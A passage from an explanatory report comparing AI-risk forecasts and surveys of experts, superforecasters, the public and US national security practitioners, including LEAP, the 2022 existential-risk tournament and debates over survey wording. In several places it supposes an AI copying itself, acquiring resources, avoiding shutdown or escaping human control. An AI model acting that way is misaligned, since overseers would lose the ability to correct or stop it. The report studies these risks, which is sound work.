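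However, the result depends on the analysis. When the team compared the 71 statements instead of the people, risk had almost the same weight for experts (−0.483) and the public (−0.504), while benefit weighed somewhat more for the experts. So it isn't clear that an expert who sees a given danger cares less about it than a member of the public would. The equations also show only how opinions go together, not which causes which. People who already like AI may rate it as more useful and less risky for that reason.

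Overall, the public valued AI at −19.7 and the experts at −4.0, a gap of 15.7 points. The same equations can show how much of this gap comes from differences in perceived risk and how much from differences in perceived benefit. The public's equation predicts that the average member of the public would value AI 5.6 points higher if they saw as little risk as the average expert, and 14.4 points higher, almost the whole gap, if they saw as much benefit, with their other views unchanged in each case. Together these changes come to 20 points, more than the actual gap, because the experts' equation starts from a lower value and gives less weight to benefits.

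For example, experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, with scores of 57 and 46, and both groups rated the risk at just under 50. But the public gave these job losses a value of −34, while the experts gave them a roughly neutral 3. The experts apparently saw some benefit, perhaps higher productivity or less tedious work. This may help explain why so few of Pew's experts were highly concerned about jobs, although many expected losses.

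### Comparisons repeated over the years

All four studies compared experts and the public only once, so they can't show whether the gap is growing. The long-running surveys by AI Impacts and Pew can't show this either, because AI Impacts surveys only researchers and Pew has surveyed experts only once. In Pew's polls, more of the public expected job losses in 2026 than in 2024, but there is no new figure to show whether the share of experts expecting them also rose from 39 percent.

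The insurer AXA's annual *Future Risks Report* comes closer to a regular comparison. It ranks the emerging risks that most concern a panel of experts and members of the public in several countries. The experts, however, are risk professionals, many of them in insurance. They know a lot about what disasters cost and which ones their clients fear, but most have never built an AI system.

In AXA's 2023 report, the first since ChatGPT's release, AI and big data rose from fourteenth to fourth in the experts' ranking. The rise is good evidence that insurers had noticed the technology, but it doesn't show what AI researchers thought. A risk can also move up the ranking because other fears fade, as fear of pandemics had by then. Because the report combines AI with big data, it doesn't distinguish concern about a rogue AI agent from concern about a leaked customer database.

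### A gap measured before 2026

The London results appeared in March 2026, but the researchers surveyed had answered in the summer of 2024. The Aachen team published its preprint in August 2025. All four groups of experts therefore answered before the break-in of July 2026 and most of that year's calls for a slowdown.

The large gap on benefits may well remain, since these events gave the public little reason to expect more benefit from AI, or researchers to expect less. Views on loss of control are more likely to have changed. The Aachen experts thought it unlikely that AI would escape human control within ten years, while the public thought it slightly more likely than not. The July break-in could bring the experts closer to the public's view.

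## Forecasts of specific harms by experts, superforecasters and the public

In forecasting panels, organisers ask experts and members of the public how likely a particular disaster is. The organisers can score the forecasts once the outcome is known, which gives some evidence about how far to trust each group.

### How a forecasting panel works

The psychologist Philip Tetlock realised early in his research on prediction that experts are often too vague to be proved wrong. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives the example of a pundit who warns that a country may soon face a currency crisis, without defining a crisis or giving a deadline. Tetlock's remedy was to define the event, set a deadline and wait to see whether it happened.

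Panel organisers therefore try to write questions whose answers people can later agree on. Forecasters answer with a probability or, for a quantity such as the cost of cybercrime, with the figure they think it has an even chance of exceeding. They also write down their reasons, and the organisers score the answers after the deadline. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 80 percent scores 0.04 and one who gave it 20 percent scores 0.64. Anyone can score 0.25 by always answering 50 percent.

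The Forecasting Research Institute has run an expert panel called LEAP since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts on the panel, including technical staff at frontier AI companies. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2 percent of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

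In the first three surveys, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts, so whether an expert worked on the technology made little difference. However, most of the questions were about AI's progress and adoption, not its dangers.

### The 2022 tournament

The Institute had already tested whether argument could bring the forecasts of experts and superforecasters closer together. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or one of the other threats. They forecast alone at first, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams. The longest-range questions extended to 2100, too far off to reward accuracy, so the organisers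 rewarded participants for predicting the others' answers to those questions.

The table gives the median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The expert figures cover only the AI specialists in the first two rows and all the experts in the last two.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
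|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The Institute published the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The Longterm Wiki says the debate produced minimal convergence. Participants exchanged millions of words and had a financial incentive to persuade each other, but the AI specialists still gave extinction from AI about eight times the probability that the superforecasters did.

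The experts may not have been typical of their fields. Forty-two percent of them, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. But the two groups differed less about what to do. When asked to divide extra money or researchers among the threats, both gave AI the largest share in every case but one. A superforecaster could think AI was very unlikely to cause extinction and still think too few people were working to prevent it.

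Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, warned in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events, so all these numbers could be too high or too low. The public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of 750,000 depending on the format of the question. When the Institute asked for a percentage, the median was 5 percent, close to the experts' 6. When it asked for odds and gave examples, such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million, far below the superforecasters' estimate.

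### Looking for the source of the disagreement

The follow-up project tested several explanations for the disagreement between its 22 participants, who gave AI catastrophe either a 20 percent or a 0.12 percent chance. They spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

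The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. A good crux has to be uncertain now and matter to at least one side. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated from the participants' answers that one of the top cruxes would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030, or how much evidence anyone should need before believing in an unprecedented disaster.

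The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group a 40 percent chance, that AI would severely harm humanity through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics were not confident that AI would stay safe, but they thought the danger was further off and that people would have longer to deal with it.

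### The first scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, by the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On four AI questions, three of them about language-model benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. The fourth question was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the experts gave a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Those two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, both much worse than the 0.25 anyone could get by answering 50 percent.

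Across all 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the typical member of either group did not beat a formula that assumed nothing would change. Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters in climate technology, where their forecast was further off. The median expert predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

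A sample of educated members of the public did far worse. Their average score was about what one would expect from a participant at the third percentile of the tournament.

The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term fears to trust, but they found no correlation between accuracy and long-term concern. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably either more or less worried about AI in 2100 than the least accurate quarter.

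Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. A study announced in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about human-caused epidemics, whether deliberate or accidental. The median expert put the yearly chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI reached certain benchmarks, such as matching teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Over ten years, that is about 3 percent and 14 percent. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but testing in 2025 indicated that a model already could.

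LEAP's experts have made similar mistakes. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The medians of all three groups were between 3 and 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

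### What the panel forecast in 2026

LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about the risks of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, compared with 62 percent for experts and 35 percent for the public. Experts gave a 50 percent chance that such an event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2035, and a 25 percent chance that it will happen by 2031. Multiplying these by 62 percent gives a rough overall chance of 31 percent by 2035 and 16 percent by 2031.

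An event needs to pass only one of the two thresholds, and 50 deaths is fairly low, since either of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed more. A forecaster who expects an AI-controlled vehicle or power station to cause one accident that deadly within 25 years can therefore give a high probability without believing in superintelligence.

The forecasters' written reasons support this reading. The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous and AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately turning AI into a weapon. Many of them were thinking more of unintended behaviour in ordinary systems, such as a fault in the software that balances an electricity grid, than of terrorists.

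The experts gave far lower probabilities for a much larger disaster. The Institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and described two scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

| Median expert's chance of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
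|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists thought rapid progress was more dangerous because it would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected these to frighten governments into acting before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

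Slowing AI down would not necessarily divide the risk by five. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a known flaw in conditional forecasts, which is that they compare worlds that may differ in more than one way. For example, progress might be rapid because two governments are racing and ignoring safety, in which case the race could account for some of the extra danger. The Institute claims only that the scenarios partly identify the risk from faster progress.

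Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, the median expert attributed about 30 percent of the risk to AI. Some forecasters thought AI would play a part in nearly every catastrophe, while others thought dangers such as nuclear war would remain largely separate from it.

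The experts also expected harms that do not involve mass deaths. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, mainly because of deepfakes and fraud tailored to each victim. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Those who expected more authoritarian states thought AI would improve surveillance and censorship tools.

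The survey also shows how an exact definition can exclude a relevant event. Experts gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't meet the survey's definition because Anthropic had already released the models, but a reader who wanted to know whether governments would intervene at all might reasonably have counted it.

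The same experts expect great benefits from rapid progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's next survey, in which the median expert forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. If that difference lasted from 2050 to 2100, rapid progress would save about 57 million lives. But it would also raise the chance of catastrophe by 2100 by eight percentage points. If a catastrophe killed 800 million people, a tenth of today's population, that increase would amount to 64 million expected deaths. This calculation takes the median forecasts at face value, ignores every other disease and uses the smallest event that counts as a catastrophe, but it shows why someone could accept all of these forecasts and still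 be torn about whether AI should advance quickly.

### More worried, but expecting less harm

These forecasts seem to contradict the polls. Members of the public on the panel gave a major AI disaster little more than half the probability that the experts did. Yet almost three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and Pew found the public far more likely than experts to feel more concerned than excited about AI.

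This is partly because concern ratings don't measure probability. Someone who thinks a deadly event is 70 percent likely may even be less concerned than someone who thinks it is 35 percent likely, if the first person expects AI to save many more lives than it takes.

The superforecasters gave the highest probability of a major harm event, but they also seemed the most optimistic about AI overall. A month earlier, in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers LEAP's eighth survey, 69.8 percent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public.

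The public also expects AI to advance more slowly. The median member of the public thought AI would not reliably complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours until 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. This matters because weaker AI would presumably control fewer of the systems whose failure could kill people.

Suppose two people agree that a major disaster has a 70 percent chance if AI advances rapidly and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. One thinks rapid progress is 80 percent likely, so her overall estimate of disaster is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20, or 60 percent. The other thinks it is 30 percent likely, which gives an overall estimate of 35 percent. Both are equally worried about what rapid progress would bring, and their estimates differ only because they disagree about how likely it is.

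The public's expectation of slower progress probably explains only part of the real gap, since its date of 2037 still leaves 13 years for something to go wrong before 2050. Careless answers don't seem to explain that expectation. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who hadn't, and neither group systematically expected faster progress than the other.

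The reversal may not extend to larger disasters. The Institute's published highlights of the ninth survey give the public's median only for the smaller event. The public's answers about extinction in 2022 were close to the experts' in one format and vastly lower in another, so they don't show whether the reversal extends that far.

### A question that several people misread

The answers to LEAP's most direct question about the speed of progress are hard to use. In its first survey, the Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel's members would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. Its report then said that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance. Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the Institute hadn't asked the experts for that chance.

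A share of votes is different from a probability. A candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55 percent of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of winning the election. The blogger titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* applies this distinction to the panel's question. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. If the Institute reported that figure as her probability of rapid progress, it would overstate her view by more than half.

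Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The scenarios took up three and a half pages, and one superforecaster later admitted he had answered the simpler question by mistake. It is therefore unclear which question the 23 percent figure reflects.

The Institute corrected the wording in its paper and in its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. It defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Karger added that several other pieces of evidence supported each of the paper's five main findings. titotal accepted both points but recommended asking for the probability directly and adding a second question that the Institute could score, which seems the better solution.

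Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher. An expert who expected less progress had no suitable answer. One of the paper's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the closest match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

The error doesn't affect the 2026 catastrophe forecasts, in which the Institute asked for a probability within each scenario. But it makes them harder to combine into one overall figure. Combining 2 percent under slow progress with 10 percent under rapid progress requires knowing how likely the experts think each scenario is, and the 23 percent figure can't be used for that.

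### Events without precedent

Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened. Insurers can estimate next year's car crashes from last year's, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting craters and tracking orbits. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no comparable record for extinction from AI and no accepted theory from which to calculate its probability. In their view, any estimate is therefore a guess that looks more rigorous than it is because it is expressed as a number. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable.

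Scoring can't solve this problem, because forecasts of extinction can be scored only if humanity survives. If one person gives extinction by 2030 a 3 percent chance and another gives it 0.4 percent, and humanity survives, their Brier scores are 0.0009 and 0.000016. Both are close to zero, which is a perfect score.

Long-range forecasting can have some value where events have precedents. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help over decades, though it is hard to know beforehand on which questions. The specialists in nuclear weapons could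 also learn from earlier cases of countries acquiring them.

People also use the same number to mean different things. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that people inside an AI laboratory can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas hardly anyone would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Geoffrey Hinton called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but said nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. LEAP's median expert put the chance of a far smaller catastrophe by 2050 at only 5 percent, even assuming rapid AI progress.

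Harford sees more promise in forecasts of smaller losses, which people can observe and perhaps use to learn about larger ones. He describes a new project in which AI systems forecast disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance of AI causing a disaster of the largest size at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, though they did significantly worse on conditional ones in a test about a year earlier.

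If AI faults in power grids and vehicles kill hundreds of people over the next few years, forecasters will have good reason to raise their estimates of the risk of similar accidents. They will learn less about the risk of losing control of AI, because a faulty grid controller doesn't try to stop engineers from switching it off.

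## How national security practitioners see the risk

National security practitioners decide how armies and intelligence agencies use AI, which few people on forecasting panels do. They write threat assessments, set the rules for weapons and advise the politicians who make laws, so their view of the danger affects policy even when it is mistaken. Most are experts in threats, such as how a hostile state plans an attack, and have never built an AI system.

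National security practitioners usually analyse risk in a way that fits attacks better than accidents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, uses a standard formula in which risk equals threat × vulnerability × consequence. "Threat" covers who might cause harm, what they intend and what they can do. A terrorist who uses an AI model fits this easily, but a program that misreads a radar signal has no intent, so an analyst would normally list it as a vulnerability. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that AI beyond human control would blur the distinction between threat and vulnerability, because a weakness in supervision would create a new threat.

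### What 111 practitioners feared

The best evidence of what practitioners think is a survey of 111 Americans by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They collected answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026, ending shortly before news of the July break-in, and published the results in September.

Respondents ranked the three greatest threats that AI poses to U.S. national security. Seventy-two percent put adversarial misuse, such as an enemy's use of AI to make biological or cyber weapons, in their top three. Automated disinformation came second at 51 percent, and security weaknesses in AI systems tied with the gradual ceding of human agency to AI at 39 percent. The ceding of human agency is the only one of these threats that does not require an enemy, and it is the closest to what Weizenbaum feared.

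The order changed when the question was about AI in the armed forces. The top concern, which 62 percent put in their top three, was that AI would speed up military decisions beyond people's ability to command. Lethal systems that act without human authorisation came next, followed by enemy AI that erodes American technological superiority. These practitioners seem to fear that an enemy will misuse its AI and that they will lose control of their own. For example, a warship's software might detect a missile and recommend a response within a second. The captain could refuse, but would have no time to check whether the missile was real.

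The 42 people who answered the optional questions on nuclear weapons were especially worried about errors. Half found the use of AI in nuclear command systems concerning, while 21 percent saw it as positive. Sixty-two percent put mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations among the top three risks, and the same share chose automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. In written answers, they worried more about a false warning leading to accidental war than about a deliberate attack.

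Only about 25 people answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons, and 70 percent of them said that AI already adds meaningfully to the risk of bioweapons or will within two to three years. Their level of agreement surprised Melissa Hopkins, an adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes her as saying that she hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. The builders may be playing down a danger in their own work, or the practitioners may underestimate how hard it is to turn a design into a weapon. Some practitioners did point to this difficulty, writing that growing, storing and spreading a pathogen matters much more than designing one.

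### Loss of control and the "Compton constant"

Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, but they disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15 to 75 percent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mistakenly say in their web summary that 33 percent of respondents expected this to happen, when 33 percent was the median probability respondents gave.

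Respondents gave much lower probabilities to mass death. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Someone who gives loss of control a 33 percent chance and such a catastrophe 3 percent must think that at least ten out of eleven losses of control would not kill that many people before 2050. They may imagine a rogue program that does limited damage, or they may think people could lose power over AI and still survive. The web summary describes the scenario as one with "no way to regain" control, which would favour the second explanation, but the full report's version doesn't include those words.

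In their foreword, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner compared the survey with a decision the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942. Some colleagues on the American atomic bomb project had asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to a 1959 account by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and he continued because the calculated chance was slightly lower. Shanahan and Reiner wanted a "Compton constant" for AI, by which they meant how policymakers weigh the risk of losing control against the benefits of having the technology. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, had used the term in 2025 for the probability that a race to build AGI ends in loss of control.

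The survey therefore also asked how high a risk of catastrophe respondents would accept to lead in AI, given the economic and strategic gains. Thirty-five percent set the limit below 1 percent, 26 percent set it at 5 percent or higher, and 24 percent were too uncertain to set one. A limit just under 1 percent would still be about 3,000 times Compton's. His colleagues could also estimate how fast a reaction in air would produce heat and how fast the air would lose it, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI.

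Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents how high the risk of catastrophe was and how much risk they considered acceptable. Of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, 61 percent put the risk at or above their limit. About 25 put it in a higher range than their limit, nine put both in the same range, and 22 put the risk lower. The nine answers are ambiguous, because a person who chose "1 to 5 percent" twice might think the risk is 2 percent and accept 4. If those nine are not counted as reaching their limit, the share falls to 45 percent. The foreword's claim that "a majority of respondents" had reached or passed their limit is wrong, since only about 34 of the 111 respondents had. It is still troubling that so many experienced officials think their country is running a risk they consider unacceptable.

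### Red lines

Respondents also chose which uses of AI they would prohibit to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not control nuclear command systems autonomously | 89% |
| AI must not start military action that could lead to escalation between states | 70% |
| AI must not carry out cyber operations autonomously | 67% |
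| AI must not escalate a military operation autonomously | 65% |
| AI must not kill without human authorisation | 56% |
| AI must not take part in mass surveillance | 52% |

The near-unanimous position on nuclear weapons would require little change, because American policy already reserves the launch decision for people. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on AI in that decision but did not include a proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. Support for the other limits was much lower, perhaps partly because a defence against missiles or drones sometimes has to fire faster than a person can approve each shot.

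Practitioners were most divided over the two least popular red lines, which would limit autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. These limits mattered most to Anthropic, whose contract negotiations with the Pentagon broke down over them in early 2026. The company's position wasn't eccentric, since small majorities of the practitioners would have supported both limits.

Respondents differed more clearly from the industry on future research. When offered four combinations of autonomy and generality, only 10 percent wanted developers to prioritize AI that is both highly autonomous and general-purpose, which is what the frontier companies are trying to build. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements for weapons that use AI.

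### Who answered

The researchers sent 350 invitations through their professional networks, asked respondents to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. About 32 percent of those invited finished it, three times the response rate of Grace's fourth survey of AI researchers. But a good response rate doesn't help much if the invitations went to an unusual group. Eighty-five percent of the respondents worked on the risks and opportunities of AI in their jobs, and more than half named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise. Many of them are therefore AI-risk specialists as well as national security practitioners. Practitioners who don't work on AI, such as submarine commanders or specialists in Russian logistics, might answer quite differently.

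The Future of Life Institute's funding may also have attracted people who already feared loss of control. If so, that fear probably ranked higher than it would among typical officials. Misuse still came first, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the 33 and 61 percent figures. But the ranking has another weakness, because every respondent saw the options in the same order and people tend to favour the first few items on a list.

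### From "safety" to "security"

Official documents give a government's public position, unlike the survey, which individuals answered in confidence. In 2025 the British and American governments both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the American government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

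Safety usually means protection from accidents, and security means protection from enemies, so the British change moved the emphasis from unintended behaviour to misuse. It also left out some kinds of societal disruption, including biased decisions, which worried Pew's experts and the public equally. But the institute kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. The institute's work therefore changed less than its name suggests, at least on the most extreme risks.

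### The American threat assessments

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the last three annual threat assessments by US intelligence agencies. The 2024 assessment covered dangers including new chemical weapons, fake content and authoritarian governments' use of AI to watch and repress their own people. The 2025 assessment emphasized Russia's use of AI in battle and China's plan to become the most influential AI power by 2030. The 2026 assessment calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and treats it as affecting nearly every other threat. According to the agencies, AI has already influenced the choice of targets in recent wars.

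Defense One found almost nothing about disinformation or election interference in the 2026 assessment, but about half of the practitioners surveyed a few weeks later put automated disinformation among their top three threats. The Trump administration had spent the previous year dismantling government programmes against misinformation, which may explain the omission better than any decline in the danger would. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said the same week that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level".

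The assessment warns that autonomous weapons need careful engineering before armies use them widely, but it gives little attention to loss of control. This is partly because, as its introduction states, it concentrates on the most direct and serious threats, mainly over the next year (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). A serious danger that an official expects in 2032 would barely qualify.

### Falling behind as a security risk

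The Pentagon's strategy goes further and weighs the danger of faulty AI against the danger of delay. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and wants the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also lists testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers" to eliminate and creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

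Hegseth also redefines "responsible AI" in a section of the memorandum headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." The section requires models free of "ideological 'tuning'" and contracts that permit any lawful use, instead of limits on what the software may do. The contract requirement conflicts directly with the kind of limits Anthropic wanted.

Some officials think the armed forces have been too cautious about AI. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, believes the Pentagon has used too little of it. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises Hegseth's memorandum for rewarding the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair, since Hegseth also asks for measures of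 how AI affects military missions. But he sets a deadline for new models and no minimum standard of reliability, and busy programme managers will probably pay more attention to the deadline.

Delay can be dangerous. Suppose that six more months of testing would cut the chance of a disastrous malfunction from 6 to 2 percent, but raise the chance that China gains a decisive military advantage from 10 to 13 percent. Testing would reduce one risk by four percentage points and increase the other by three, so it is worthwhile if the malfunction would be at least three-quarters as bad as China's advantage. It might be right to rush software that schedules repairs but keep testing software that identifies missiles. The Pentagon's memorandum gives no probabilities and applies the same rule to both kinds of software.

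If the United States and China both skip the testing, neither gains much of an advantage, and both face the 6 percent risk of a malfunction. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions make the other feel less safe. Among the practitioners, 54 percent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the two countries, and 7 percent expected it to reduce that risk.

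"Falling behind" can also mean several things. The memorandum is mainly about how quickly soldiers and officials adopt AI, while the threat assessment stresses China's talent, data and government funding. One practitioner thought the decisive contest might be over whose models other countries' governments and armies come to depend on. The United States could lead in one of these and trail in another, so evidence that China is catching up in one doesn't justify haste in all of them.

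Fear of falling behind in AI predates the Trump administration. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* found near-consensus among the officials, companies and academics it consulted that the country urgently needed to invest more in AI. They also agreed that the country had a responsibility to develop it according to democratic principles. The 2026 memorandum expresses the same urgency but leaves out most of the restraint.

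The practitioners were more cautious than the memorandum. When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38 percent chose a balanced approach, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. Only 2 percent strongly favoured speed. But some shared Hegseth's impatience, and one wrote that leaders had "focused too much on the risk". Official strategies are therefore weak evidence of what most officials believe.

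### Closer to technologists or to the public?

The table compares the practitioners with AI researchers and the American public. The researchers' figures come from Grace's fourth survey, except the last, which comes from the London survey. The public's figures come from Quinnipiac, YouGov and AP-NORC polls. The groups were asked different questions, so the percentages in a row can't show which group is more worried.

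| Risk | Practitioners | AI researchers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 72% put it in their top three | About 70% see substantial or extreme cause for concern about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools | 52% find it more concerning than autonomous agents |
| Loss of control | 39% put the gradual ceding of agency in their top three | 46% see substantial or extreme cause for concern about powerful AI with badly set goals | 33% find autonomous agents more concerning than misuse |
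| False information | 51% put automated disinformation in their top three | 83% see substantial or extreme cause for concern | 63% are very concerned about deepfakes |
| Extinction | Most give it less than 1% within 50 years | Median of 10%, including permanent disempowerment | 45% are concerned |
| Rivalry between states | 54% expect more risk of U.S.–China escalation | 0.2% name geopolitics as their main worry | Slightly under half call competing with China very or extremely important |

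All three groups put misuse ahead of loss of control. They also worry about false information, though they have different victims in mind. YouGov's respondents were concerned about misleading video and audio that anyone might come across online. The practitioners worried about automated influence campaigns that governments can't counter in time, and about fabricated intelligence reports that mislead a president during a crisis.

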